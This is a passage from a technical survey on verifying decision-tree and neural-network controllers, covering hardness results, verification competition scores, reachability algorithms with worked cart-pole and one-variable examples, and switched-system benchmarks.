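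A tree ensemble, which adds up the outputs of many trees, has the same worst case. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) proves this with one small tree for each clause of a 3-SAT formula. The tree for "A or not B or C" tests A, then B, then C. It outputs 1 if the clause is true and minus the number of trees if it is false. With 100 clauses, the sum is 100 if every clause is true. A single false clause contributes −100 and the other 99 trees add at most 99, so the sum is at most −1. Finding an input with a positive sum therefore solves the 3-SAT problem.

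Each of these trees has three tests and four leaves, so a person could check any one of them quickly. The difficulty comes from adding their outputs. An input falls into one leaf of every tree, so 100 trees allow up to 4¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves. The cart-pole tree has the advantage because its cases are few and already written out, not because it is symbolic or readable. An ensemble and a network both define their cases implicitly.

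A neural network's cases can be written out too. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) presents an algorithm that converts ReLU controllers with a discrete choice of action into exactly equivalent soft decision trees, which test weighted sums of the inputs instead of single inputs. The algorithm prunes redundant branches during the conversion, which made formal verification easier on two simulated control tasks from OpenAI Gym. It cannot do this for every network unless NP-complete problems are easy to solve. If they are not, some networks have only enormous equivalent trees, or smaller ones that take very long to find.

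Both hardness proofs also use one input per logical variable, but many controllers have only a few inputs. The cart-pole network with sixteen hidden units has 65,536 conceivable combinations of active and inactive units, but with four inputs at most 2,517 of them can occur. 100 trees with three tests each contain 300 thresholds. If these are spread evenly over four inputs, they divide the input space into at most 76⁴ boxes, or about 33 million, which a computer can check one by one. Having few inputs helps less with deeper networks, because each added layer can divide every existing region again.

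### The racing programs of 2018

When Verma and colleagues argued for programs over networks, part of their evidence was a set of proofs about the policy alone. Their acceleration program for the racing simulator TORCS receives readings from 29 sensors and uses two of them, the engine speed and the car's distance from the middle of the track. With R for the engine speed at each step and T for a target speed, the program computes

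$$A_k = 3.97\,(T-R_k) + 0.01\sum_{i=k-4}^{k}(T-R_i) + 48.79\,(R_{k-1}-R_k)$$

The target T is 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the middle of the track, and 0.40 otherwise.

They proved that this program is smooth: if the last six changes in engine speed add up to less than 0.006, the acceleration changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. This limit is easy to check by hand. The changes in engine speed can contribute at most (3.97 + 0.01 + 48.79) × 0.006, or about 0.317. The car may also enter or leave the middle strip, which shifts the target by 0.04 and adds about 0.161. The total is 0.478, a third of which comes from the jump between the two rules. They proved a similar limit of 0.11 for a steering program.

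Verma and colleagues also proved that the acceleration always lies between −54.53 and 53.03, provided the sensors stay within their normal ranges. Plain interval arithmetic on the formula above gives about −51.2 to 50.6. They concede that such limits are of little use in TORCS, since the simulator cuts off extreme actions. These are real proofs, but of weak properties, and none of them concerns whether the car stays on the track.

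Verma and colleagues did not try to verify the corresponding network because it was wider than any on which Katz and colleagues had tested Reluplex. The difference in size was greater than the widths they compared suggest. The ACAS Xu networks in those tests, which issue collision warnings to aircraft, each have 300 units in total across six layers, while the racing network had at least 1,800.

### Network verifiers in 2026

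The VNN-COMP competition has measured progress in neural network verification since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. All tools run on rented machines of equal cost.

In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 of 3,373 instances, or 94 per cent. It combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It also won in 2025, when only seven tools took part (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Vibecheck, a newcomer, came second with 3,108 instances. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University had the AI coding agent Claude Code write it over two months. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third,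 and NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, came fourth.

The benchmarks closest to control gave these results:

| Benchmark | Subject | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision warnings | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| LinearizeNN | Steering a taxiing aircraft | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| TLLVerifyBench | Randomly generated networks with two inputs | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
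| cersyve | Safety certificates for control tasks | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a simulated drone | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| NN4Sys | Databases and video streaming | 194 | 194 | 184 | 163 |
| Adaptive cruise control | Car following | 50 | 50 | 49 | 49 |

α,β-CROWN solved all 614. On ACAS Xu, the original verification attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved every instance within a limit of 116 seconds, often in about two. Networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters posed no problem either, which shows that size alone is a poor guide to difficulty.

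These scores need some discounting. The α,β-CROWN team proposed NN4Sys and LSNC-ReLU, the two benchmarks on which PyRAT fell furthest behind. The networks in cersyve and LSNC-ReLU also include a model of the plant, so those instances test more than the policy.

Even so, the 2018 argument from size is now much weaker. One competition benchmark uses image classifiers with 1,750 units in seven layers of 250, about as large as the racing network. The best tools settled 152 of its 180 instances, with a time limit averaging 30 seconds per instance, though only 25 of the answers were proofs and the other 127 were counterexamples. The hardest benchmarks in the competition also involve images, where a network has thousands of inputs. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 instances on one set of image classifiers that its designer chose for their difficulty.

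Trees still have the advantage of a simpler verifier, which the scores don't measure. A program that compares boxes fits on a page, and anyone can check it. Network verifiers are large programs that use rounded numbers, and some make mistakes. NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. On the 50 instances of the cruise-control benchmark, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and Vibecheck for 17 counterexamples, so at least one property counted as both proved and violated. The rules allow this if the counterexample violates the property only within a rounding tolerance of 0.0001. As a long-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want tools to output proofs that others can check.

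Switching made verification harder in one case from NN4Sys, a learned database index that originally consisted of several networks arranged in a tree. The top network predicted a record's rough position, and that prediction determined which smaller network computed the exact position. The standard tools did not support this switch, so the designers trained one larger network to replace the tree. A verifier could in principle check each small network on the inputs that lead to it, just as one checks the leaves of a decision tree. But existing tools are built for a single network made of standard operations, so a rule-like structure can be a disadvantage with them.

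### Properties over the whole input range

Competition instances often cover only a small region of inputs, such as slight changes to one image. For a controller, a guarantee over the whole operating range would be better. In *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) tried to get such guarantees for three neural networks that manage computer networks. Pensieve picks the quality of streamed video, CMARS divides radio capacity among groups of users, and Aurora sets the rate at which a computer sends data.

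Some properties compare the policy's actions on two related inputs. For Pensieve, a monotonicity property is that a faster connection should not lead to much lower video quality. A robustness property is that a tiny change in the measurements should not change the action much. The word "much" is necessary because a policy that chooses among discrete actions changes its action abruptly at a switching boundary, so it would fail a property that allowed no change at all.

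Zangooei and colleagues check such a property by placing two copies of the network side by side and linking their inputs. Standard verifiers cannot easily handle "the action with the highest score", so the team lists every forbidden pair of actions and checks each pair separately. Pensieve has six quality levels, and a drop of three or more counts as a violation, which gives six forbidden pairs. A version of CMARS with 30 actions has 105. The property holds if the verifiers rule out every pair.

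The tests used three verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, with a ten-minute limit per query. When each Pensieve input could vary over 60 or 80 per cent of its range, the verifiers settled most queries. Over the full range, many more queries timed out. Halving the width of Pensieve's layers from 128 to 64 units reduced the number of unsettled queries by about 45 per cent, with almost no loss in performance. The share of unsettled queries also varied between versions of the same network saved at different points in training, so size was not the only factor.

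For Aurora, all three verifiers proved all three properties over 70 per cent of each input's range. Because Aurora has nine inputs, this covers about 4 per cent of the input space (0.7⁹). Over the full range, only the mixed-integer solver finished, and it found violations of every property. In one version of CMARS, when there was little traffic and few active devices, a change of 0.001 in the inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the allocation from 3 units of radio capacity to 29.

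These results look worse than the competition's, but the problems are larger. The wider Pensieve network has 896 ReLU units, so two copies have 1,792, and the inputs range over far more than a small neighbourhood. Using several verifiers also mattered, since about 60 per cent of the queries settled for this network were settled by only one of the two verifiers that could run on it.

To check a property that compares two inputs to a single tree, a program examines pairs of leaves. It looks for two leaves whose actions form a forbidden pair and whose boxes are close enough for the allowed change in input to lead from one to the other. The running-robot tree would have about 24 million pairs, which would still take only seconds to check. But a tree this easy to check may not behave like the network it imitates. Zangooei and colleagues cite Metis, a system that distils networking policies into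 decision trees, whose developers reported only 84 per cent agreement with the original network.

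## Tracking a switching policy over a limited time

A safety proof for the closed loop has to follow every possible state through many decisions, because each action moves the plant to a new state, where the policy chooses again. With a decision tree, computing the actions is still the easy part. Tracking the states is harder, because the tree repeatedly splits the set of possible states, and each split tends to make the pieces slightly larger than they should be.

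### The algorithm

The algorithm of Schilling and colleagues keeps a queue of sets of states, each with the time at which the plant could be in it. At first the queue holds only the starting set, at time zero. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Take a set from the queue. If it has reached the time limit, discard it and take the next.
2. Push the set down the tree. If every state in it passes the test at a node, the whole set goes left, and if every state fails, it goes right. If the set straddles the threshold, split it there and send one part down each branch.
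3. When a part arrives at a leaf, pair it with that leaf's action.
4. For each part, hold the action fixed and follow the equations of motion for one control period. Compute one set that contains every state the plant can pass through during the period, and another for the states at its end.
5. Add the first of these sets to the record of reachable states, and put the second in the queue with its new time.

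When the queue is empty, the record contains the whole reachable set, and the loop is safe if the record contains no unsafe state. The record covers whole periods, so it also includes any violation between two control decisions. Only step 2 depends on the tree, so the other steps work for any policy with a finite list of actions, as long as a set of states can be sorted by the action they get.

Step 4 uses Taylor models, which describe a set by a polynomial and an error interval. Schilling and colleagues give the example of x² − x + 1 for x between −1 and 1, with an error between −0.5 and 0.5. The polynomial ranges from 0.75 to 3, so the set runs from 0.25 to 3.5. For the cart-pole under a push to the right, a short Taylor model of the angle after time t is

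$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 + \omega_0 t + (4.37\,\theta_0 - 4.054)\,t^2 + r$$

Here θ₀ and ω₀ are the angle and its rate of change at the start. If both are within 0.05 of zero, the error r stays within ±0.000002 for a whole control period. The polynomial links each starting state to the state it leads to, so the set keeps its shape as it moves.

Splitting the set destroys this connection. The part of a curved set on one side of a threshold is hard to describe with a polynomial, so the algorithm first puts a box around the set and then cuts the box, which is easy because both halves are also boxes. But the box also contains states that were not in the set. If the set falls entirely on one side of the threshold, the algorithm doesn't need to split it and keeps the Taylor model.

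### One control period by hand

Suppose the cart starts at rest at the centre of the track, with θ and ω each between −0.05 and 0.05. Schilling and colleagues use this starting box in their illustration. The cart-pole tree pushes left if θ ≤ −0.014 or ω ≤ −0.201, and right otherwise.

The box straddles the first threshold, so the algorithm splits it:

- Part A has θ between −0.05 and −0.014. The tree pushes left.
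- Part B has θ between −0.014 and 0.05. It goes on to the second test, where every state has ω well above −0.201, so the tree pushes right.

A push to the left accelerates the pole to the right. From the equations of motion, the acceleration in part A stays between 7.66 and 8.01 throughout the period. Over 0.02 time units, this adds between 0.153 and 0.161 to ω. The angle changes by 0.02 times the initial ω, plus 0.0002 times the acceleration. In part B, the acceleration stays between −8.26 and −7.66, and the same arithmetic applies. Rounding outwards gives these boxes at the end of the period:

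| Part | Push | θ | ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left | −0.0495 to −0.0113 | 0.103 to 0.211 |
| B | Right | −0.0167 to 0.0495 | −0.216 to −0.103 |

The cart has also moved about 0.002 to one side and picked up a speed of about 0.19, but the tree doesn't test either value. The pole reaches its largest angle during the period, 0.0502, when it starts at θ = 0.05 and ω = 0.05 and swings a little further before the push turns it back. This angle is below the limit of 0.06, so the first period is safe.

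At the next decision, both boxes straddle θ = −0.014, so each splits in two. The right-hand piece of part B also straddles ω = −0.201 and splits again. This leaves five sets to follow, and real runs enter all five.

The box around part B is already too large. For example, it contains the state θ = 0.049 and ω = −0.21, but a pole that ends the period with ω = −0.21 cannot have an angle above 0.02. The true set is a slanted shape with almost the same area as part B had at the start, while the box around it is about 16 per cent larger. If the analysis drew a new box in every period and each one added 16 per cent, the area would grow about fortyfold in 25 periods. This accumulation of error is called the wrapping effect.

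### Why the sets multiply

Path explosion is the growth in the number of sets along a run. A tree with ℓ leaves can produce at most ℓᵏ sets over k control periods, which gives the 3²⁵ for the cart-pole tree. In the hand calculation, two decisions produced five sets out of a possible nine.

Some splits are unnecessary because both sides get the same action. A set with θ between −0.02 and 0 and ω between −0.3 and −0.25 straddles the first threshold of the cart-pole tree, but the tree's output is to push left everywhere in the set. The algorithm therefore leaves such a set whole without losing precision.

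Sharing an action doesn't always help, though. *Verification of AI-controlled systems* (Schilling, 2023) gives the example of a tree that chooses one action when x₁ and x₂ are both positive or both at most zero, and the other action otherwise, so its leaves form a chequerboard. The tree splits a box around the origin into four parts, and the two parts that share an action touch only at a corner. Any box that contains both also contains the other two, so the analysis has to follow all four separately.

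The algorithm can also drop a set if the sets it has already explored cover it, because it has already accounted for everything the plant can do from there. Checking this is difficult for Taylor models and easy for boxes, so Schilling and colleagues do it only after a split. The check also allowed them to extend the cart-pole result to unlimited time.

Merging reduces the number of sets more drastically by replacing several sets with one box that encloses them. If we merge A and B at the end of the first period, the new box has θ between −0.0495 and 0.0495 and ω between −0.216 and 0.211. It includes the state in which the pole leans right by 0.0495 and swings right at 0.211. No run produces this state, because only left-leaning poles have been pushed to swing right that fast.

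If we keep merging all the sets after each period, the largest angle in the box rises to 0.052, then 0.058, then 0.067. The analysis therefore reports a possible violation in the fourth period. This is a false alarm. Schilling and colleagues kept the sets separate and proved that the angle never exceeds 0.06 from any of these starting states. A good analysis has to merge nearly identical sets while keeping those moving in different directions separate.

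An engineer who gets such an alarm can simulate the plant from nearby starting states. If a run violates the limit, the controller is unsafe. If none does, the usual next step is to divide the starting set into smaller sets and analyse each separately, because a smaller set is more likely to fall entirely on one side of a threshold. The analysis then starts with more sets but often needs fewer splits later.

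### Three control tasks

Schilling and colleagues tested the algorithm on three standard problems, using trees they had distilled from neural networks and then pruned by hand. The first was the cart-pole, and the second was the acrobot, two linked rods that hang from a fixed point and have to swing until the free end reaches a given height. In the third, mountain-car, a car with a weak engine has to back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other.

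| System | Tree nodes | Actions | Control periods | Time, averaged over ten runs | Time given in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 5 | 2 | 25 | 15 s | 40 s |
| Acrobot, first tree | 7 | 2 | up to 500 | 101 s | 100 s |
| Acrobot, second tree | 9 | 2 | up to 500 | 113 s | 112 s |
| Mountain-car | 9 | 3 | up to 132 | 7 s | 16 s |

The averages come from a table in the paper. The paper's text lists longer times for the cart-pole and mountain-car, and the difference is unexplained. By either set of times, every proof finished in under two minutes on an ordinary laptop.

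The proofs cover starting sets of very different sizes. The cart-pole proof covers two boxes of states in which the pole may be leaning and swinging. In mountain-car, the car starts at rest within a stretch 0.06 wide. The acrobot also starts at rest, either at one exact position or in a square 0.001 radians wide. The acrobot result therefore covers little more than two simulated runs would, although even a tiny set can spread considerably over a few hundred control periods.

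The acrobot's policy receives sines and cosines of the angles, so the algorithm has to transform each set before passing it down the tree and convert the pieces back after a split. If a transformation has no inverse, the algorithm sends the whole set down every branch that any part of it enters, which is sound but less precise. Mountain-car moves in discrete steps, so the algorithm needs only the states at the end of each step.

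Analysing a nine-node tree took 113 seconds for the acrobot and 7 for mountain-car. The plants differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but tree size alone doesn't determine the running time. In the experience of Schilling and colleagues, the running time depends most on how often the set of states partly crosses a switching boundary. They published no counts of crossings, but their judgement fits the hand calculation, where every such crossing added a set to follow and forced the analysis to draw a box. Many leaves may also share an action, and runs may never enter some of them. Their drone-steering tree has 89 leaves and runs for 30 periods, which allows about 3 × 10⁵⁸ sets, yet the analysis finished in minutes.

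Schilling and colleagues could not verify a cart-pole that starts with the pole hanging down. They call this a preliminary attempt and don't say what went wrong. Swinging the pole up takes it through large angles and high speeds, so the sets of states probably stretch much more than they do when the pole is near upright. The successful cart-pole proof starts with the pole within about three degrees of vertical. They also concede that none of the three tasks really needs a decision tree.

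On the cart-pole, the general tool JuliaReach took 22 seconds to complete four of the 25 control periods, then got stuck at the first split. It printed errors about numerical instability, and Schilling and colleagues stopped it after several minutes without progress. It got stuck at the first split in the other problems too. JuliaReach treats the automaton as a black box, so it checks every possible switch between modes and computes many intersections between curved sets and guards. The specialised algorithm exploits the facts that switches happen only at the end of a control period and that most sets follow a single branch.

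The general tool may even have had the easier cart-pole problem. Both starting boxes in the main experiment straddle θ = −0.014, so they need a split at the first decision. The general tool did not need a split until the fifth period, so it probably started from a smaller set. Schilling is one of JuliaReach's developers, so clumsy use of the tool is unlikely to explain the result. But the result covers only one general tool in 2023, and others handle splits differently.

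### Switched systems in the 2026 competition

Each year at ARCH-COMP, developers run their verification tools on shared benchmarks. The systems in its two categories for linear and nonlinear motion contain no neural networks, and several have explicit modes. The organisers don't rank the tools. Althoff, Carraro and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that developers often tune the settings for each benchmark by hand. An ordinary user should therefore expect worse results.

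The benchmark closest to a switching policy is a spacecraft that approaches a target. Its controller applies one linear control law at distances above 100 metres and another below that, and it switches off the thrusters if the mission aborts. The spacecraft must stay within a cone and below a speed limit on its final approach, and it must not hit the target after an abort. Althoff and colleagues report these times for the nine variants that the organisers consider safe:

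| When the mission may abort | CORA | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 52 s | 1.1 s |
| At exactly 120 minutes | 11 s | 1.2 s |
| Between 120 and 125 minutes | 17 s | 1.2 s |
| Between 120 and 145 minutes | 27 s | 1.8 s |
| At exactly 240 minutes | 39 s | 108 s |
| Between 235 and 240 minutes | 67 s | No result |
| Between 230 and 240 minutes | 71 s | No result |
| Between 50 and 150 minutes | 120 s | No result |
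| Between 0 and 240 minutes | 239 s | No result |

The controller has the same three modes in every variant with an abort. The running time of the analysis depends on how uncertain the moment of the switch is and how late the switch comes. With a wide window, the analysis has to follow an abort from every moment in it. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, merges all the sets from which the spacecraft may abort and continues from the merged set.

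In a version of this benchmark with the full nonlinear equations of orbital motion, the abort may come between 120 and 150 minutes. Geretti (2026) reports that CORA solved it in 37 seconds, JuliaReach in 61 and DynIbex in 141. Ariadne, another reachability tool, could not finish because the abort window produced too many separate trajectories and Ariadne has no way to recombine them. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ariadne failed for the same reason a year earlier. JuliaReach took 110 seconds that year, while the times for CORA and DynIbex have hardly changed.

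Verification can be fast even when a controller switches many times. The brake benchmark in the linear category models a motor that presses a car's brake against the disc, with a controller that updates its command 1,001 times. JuliaReach verified it in 0.1 seconds and CORA in 23. The analysis has to split a set of states only when a rule treats some of them differently, and here every state gets the same update at the same moment. Adding small timing errors and uncertain parameters raised the times to 17 and 52 seconds, even though the analysis covered a shorter run.

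The gearbox benchmark has this difficulty. Two gears have to mesh, and they may slide together immediately or collide several times first, depending on the starting position. A single set of states can reach several guards at the same time. Both tools solved the two variants in two to four seconds, but the organisers had shrunk the starting sets because the outcome depends strongly on them. Covering the original range would require many separate analyses.

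Sometimes a tool can remove the switching from the model. Another benchmark describes three vehicles driving in a row, whose radio link may fail and return at any time. The vehicles follow one set of equations with the link and another without it, and the number of switches is unlimited, so following every sequence would be infeasible. CORA and JuliaReach both replaced the two modes with a single continuous system whose coefficients may vary within a range that includes both. This is an abstraction, a simpler model that allows everything the original can do and possibly more. CORA then proved a loose limit on the distance between vehicles in 8 seconds and a stricter one in 25 seconds, while JuliaReach took 22 and 180 seconds.

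The same abstraction would fail for the cart-pole tree. A model in which the push may take any value from −1 to 1 at any time includes every run of the real loop, but it also includes runs in which the cart is pushed the wrong way until the pole falls. Abstraction works for the vehicles because they keep their distance no matter when the link fails, whereas the pole stays up only because the tree outputs the right push for each state.

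Rapid switching back and forth, or chattering, causes trouble in models that may change mode at any moment. If the motion on each side of a switching boundary leads back towards it, the model can switch infinitely often in a finite time, and an analysis that follows each switch never gets past that point. One nonlinear benchmark tests a related case, in which predator and prey numbers follow a cycle that nearly touches a circular boundary, so some runs cross the circle twice and others four times or more. All four reachability tools handled it, taking from 1.6 seconds (JuliaReach) to 81 seconds (Ariadne). However, the equations are the same inside and outside the circle, so a missed crossing wouldn't change the motion.

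A policy with a fixed control period can change its action only once per period, which rules out infinite chattering. The cart-pole can still alternate between left and right pushes at almost every decision. The set then straddles the boundary period after period, and the analysis has to split it and add another box at each crossing. Thermostat designers avoid chattering by leaving a gap between the temperatures at which the heater turns on and off. A similar gap in a tree would make the policy alternate less often, but the policy would have to remember its last action.

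### When modes multiply across components

Combining components can also produce a very large number of modes, even before the system has moved. A plant with ten valves, each of which is closed, opening, open or closing, has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of valve modes, and an eleventh valve would raise this to more than four million. This growth is called state explosion, and a large plant can have it as well as path explosion, which comes from following one system through time.

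Factories and laboratories run much of their equipment with programmable logic controllers, small computers that repeatedly read sensors, apply explicit rules and set outputs. CERN (2014) describes a program from its standard library that controls equipment that is either on or off. The program has 600 lines, 60 inputs, 62 outputs and three timers, and its full model has 255 variables and about 10²¹⁸ potential states. Most of these states probably never occur, but a verifier cannot exclude them in advance.

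CERN gives no verification time for the full model. Its engineers reduced it to a model with 118 variables and about 10³⁶ states, which took the model checker NuSMV 161 seconds to verify. A model checker explores all the states of a finite model, usually by handling large groups at once. For one requirement, the engineers reduced the model further, to 33 variables and about 10¹⁰ states, and verification took half a second. Producing this smaller model automatically took about 13 seconds.

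If a requirement concerns one alarm, a reduction of this kind drops every variable that cannot influence that alarm, directly or through other variables. Checking the smaller model gives the same result as checking the full one. The more of the program a requirement depends on, the less the reduction helps. The CERN program consists entirely of explicit rules that an engineer can read, yet it still has state explosion, so readable rules do not prevent it.

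A system can gain components without gaining modes. One of the linear benchmarks models a car's powertrain, which has three modes caused by the play between gear teeth. Adding rotating masses raises the number of continuous variables from 11 to 51 but adds no modes. CORA's time for the full starting set rose from 10 seconds to 227, while JuliaReach needed less than 0.2 seconds for every variant. By contrast, adding 40 more valves with four modes each would multiply the number of mode combinations by about 10²⁴.

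Compositional proofs verify one component at a time, so the numbers of modes don't multiply. To prove that a valve never opens while its pump is off, an engineer might assume only that the pump's controller reports the pump's condition correctly, and then prove that assumption separately. Ten valves would then need ten proofs covering four modes each, instead of one proof covering a million combinations. The engineer has to find true assumptions that are strong enough to be useful, and the proofs must not depend on each other in a circle. If the components interact closely, an adequate assumption about one may be almost as complicated as the component itself.

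State explosion that comes from the plant or the surrounding software also affects neural policies. If a network controls when the ten valves open, replacing it with a tree leaves the same million combinations to verify.

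## Tracking a neural policy over a limited time

A decision tree has a short list of possible actions, each applied in a known part of the current set of states. A network that outputs a force may produce a different value for every state in the set. A verification tool therefore computes bounds on the network's output over the whole set, follows the plant for one control period under the actions within those bounds, and repeats. Tools can now bound the output of small networks well. It is harder to combine those bounds with the plant's dynamics while keeping track of which state gets which action.

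### Two control periods by hand

Take a plant with one state variable x, whose rate of change equals the action u. A network with two ReLU units sets the action every 0.5 time units, where r(z) is again the larger of zero and z:

$$\dot x = u, \qquad u = 1 - r(x+1) + r(x-1)$$

Between x = −1 and x = 1, the network outputs −x, which pushes the plant back towards zero. Outside that range, the push stays at its full strength of 1. Suppose x starts anywhere between 0.6 and 1.4 and must be below 0.5 after two control periods.

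In the real closed loop, x halves each period if it is at most 1 and falls by 0.5 if it is between 1 and 1.4. In every run, x is therefore between 0.3 and 0.9 after one period and between 0.15 and 0.45 after two, so the requirement holds.

The simplest analysis computes the range of the network's output over the starting set, −1 to −0.6, and then allows any state to occur with any action in that range. After one period, the lowest x is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 and the highest is 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1. The highest value pairs the state 1.4 with the action −0.6, which the network outputs only at x = 0.6. The computed set is now wider than the starting set, although no two real runs have moved farther apart. After the second period, the computed set is −0.4 to 1.05, and the analysis cannot prove the requirement.

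A better analysis keeps the action as a function of the starting state x₀. The unit r(x + 1) is always active on the starting set, so it causes no error. The unit r(x − 1) is undecided, but it lies between the parallel lines 0.5(x − 1) and 0.5(x − 1) + 0.2. Taking the line midway between them gives

$$u = -0.5\,x_0 - 0.4 + e, \qquad |e| \le 0.1$$

The plant moves in a straight line during the period, so its Taylor model is x₀ + ut. Inserting the formula for u gives one expression for the whole closed loop:

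$$x(t) = x_0 - (0.5\,x_0 + 0.4)\,t + e\,t$$

At t = 0.5, this is 0.75x₀ − 0.2 with an error of at most 0.05. All the resulting states are below 1, so in the second period the network's output is exactly −x and the plant halves both the state and the error. The result is 0.375x₀ − 0.1 with an error of at most 0.025, which proves the requirement.

| | After one period | After two periods |
|---|---|---|
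| Real closed loop | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.15 to 0.45 |
| Action as a function of the state | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.45 |
| Action as a range only | 0.1 to 1.1 | −0.4 to 1.05 |

With a nonlinear plant, the polynomial has more terms and the equations of motion introduce another error, but tools join the two parts in the same way.

### How errors build up

When x is between −1 and 1, the real loop multiplies the distance between two runs by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 in each period. The range-only analysis does not account for the push opposing the state, so it multiplies the width of the set by 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

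More generally, suppose that the analysis multiplies existing errors by L in each period and adds a new error of at most δ. After k periods, the total error is at most

$$\delta\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}) = \delta\,\frac{L^k - 1}{L - 1}$$

With δ = 0.001 and L = 0.9, the error never exceeds 0.01, no matter how long the run is. With L = 1.1, it reaches 1.16 after 50 periods. A controller that makes nearby runs converge is therefore easier to verify, if the analysis keeps the information that shows this convergence.

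In *POLAR-Express*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured how much this information helps. Their tool, also called POLAR-Express, carries polynomials in the starting state through every layer of the network and through the plant. For comparison, they joined the network verifier α,β-CROWN to a plant analyser called Flow*, and passed only ranges between the two. POLAR-Express proved or disproved the property on all 29 combinations of plant and network they tested, while the range-only combination did so on two. On a cruise-control problem, POLAR-Express took under five seconds, while the other gave no answer after half an hour. They were testing their own tool, but a gap of 29 to 2 is hard to explain by tuning.

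The tightest bounds on a component can be worse for the loop than looser ones. Wang and colleagues compared two polynomial approximations of a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and is often used in place of a ReLU. The first had roughly half the error of the second, but almost twice the second's error after they inserted an uncertain input into both.

Other tools preserve the dependence differently. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) gives each source of uncertainty its own symbol and keeps the symbols in the formulas for both network and plant, just as x₀ appears in both parts of the hand calculation. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes, which are boxes with slanted sides, for the network. Each conversion between the two loses some precision. Schilling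 reports that JuliaReach took 2,040 seconds on the TORA benchmark, a cart on a spring with a rotating arm. Sherlock, an older tool that needs no conversion, took 30 seconds. On a 12-variable airplane model, however, Sherlock's sets diverged, while JuliaReach finished in 29 seconds.

### Similar states, similar actions

The argument that networks can be easier to track than trees is based on continuity. A network that outputs a force produces similar forces for similar states, so a small set of states stays together.

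Suppose a tree controls the same plant and outputs −1 if x is above zero and +1 otherwise. If x starts between −0.1 and 0.1, then after one period it lies either between −0.5 and −0.4 or between 0.4 and 0.5. The analysis must either follow both sets or merge them into one set from −0.5 to 0.5, and no run can reach four fifths of that merged set. With the two-unit network, the same starting set leads to a single set from −0.05 to 0.05.

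Splitting the starting set can also help with a network, but if the plant and network are both continuous, pieces that touch at the start always touch later. In the first example, cutting the starting set at x = 1 removes the error, because the second unit is then either active or inactive throughout each piece. After one period, the pieces run from 0.3 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0.9. They still touch, so the analysis can join them again without adding error.

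The tree also has an advantage, because its action in each piece is a known constant and adds no error. *VESPA* (2026), a newer method for tree policies, relies on this too. Schilling calls the two difficulties "orthogonal": networks have infinitely many actions that vary continuously, while trees have finitely many with jumps between them. Which difficulty is worse depends on how often the set meets a switching boundary and how steep the network is.

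### Steep networks and networks that choose from a list

Suppose the two-unit network is a hundred times steeper:

$$u = 1 - r(100x+1) + r(100x-1)$$

The network's output falls from 1 to −1 between x = −0.01 and x = 0.01. Starting between −0.1 and 0.1, the system can reach every state between −0.49 and 0.49 after one period. The tree's reachable set was two pieces with a total length of only 0.2, because the tree's output jumps and leaves a gap between them that the continuous network fills.

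The bounds also become loose because both units are undecided. Enclosing each unit between parallel lines gives an action between −5.95 and 5.95, although the real action never exceeds 1. Splitting the set at −0.01 and 0.01 makes the bounds exact, but the loop still stretches the middle piece by a factor of 49. This network is harder to track than the tree, even though it is continuous.

Smooth networks have a similar problem. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, studied sigmoids that act as soft switches between two control laws:

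$$\sigma(x/s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x/s}}$$

The sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x/s)) switches more sharply as s gets smaller. Most tools approximate such a function by a Taylor polynomial around the middle of the current set. Xie and Alanwar proved that if the set is centred on the switching point and extends more than πs to either side, raising the polynomial's degree eventually makes the approximation worse. With s = 1 and x between −4 and 4, a polynomial of degree 10 is off by up to 3.46, though the sigmoid stays between 0 and 1. With s = 0.01, the set can extend only about 0.03 to either side before this happens. This limit is smallest when the set is centred on the switching point and grows as the centre moves away.

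Their remedy is to fit a Chebyshev polynomial to the whole set instead of its centre. In the same example, this polynomial is off by at most 0.0004. On a loop with a soft switch between two levels of damping, the Taylor analysis failed at step 21 of 100, while the Chebyshev analysis completed the proof. The gain was usually smaller. At degree four, the starting set could be 9 to 16 per cent wider for soft switches and 25 to 67 per cent wider for the TORA networks. There was no gain for ReLU networks. The proofs apply to a step-by-step approximation of each plant, so they don't cover its motion between steps.

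A network that picks the highest-scoring of several actions switches abruptly between them, as a tree does, but its switching boundaries are harder to divide boxes along. A tree's thresholds split a box of states into smaller boxes, while two actions' scores in a ReLU network are usually tied along a bent, slanted surface. However finely the analysis divides the set of states, some boxes still straddle this surface, and the analysis has to follow them under both actions. It also has to account for the errors in bounding the network's outputs.

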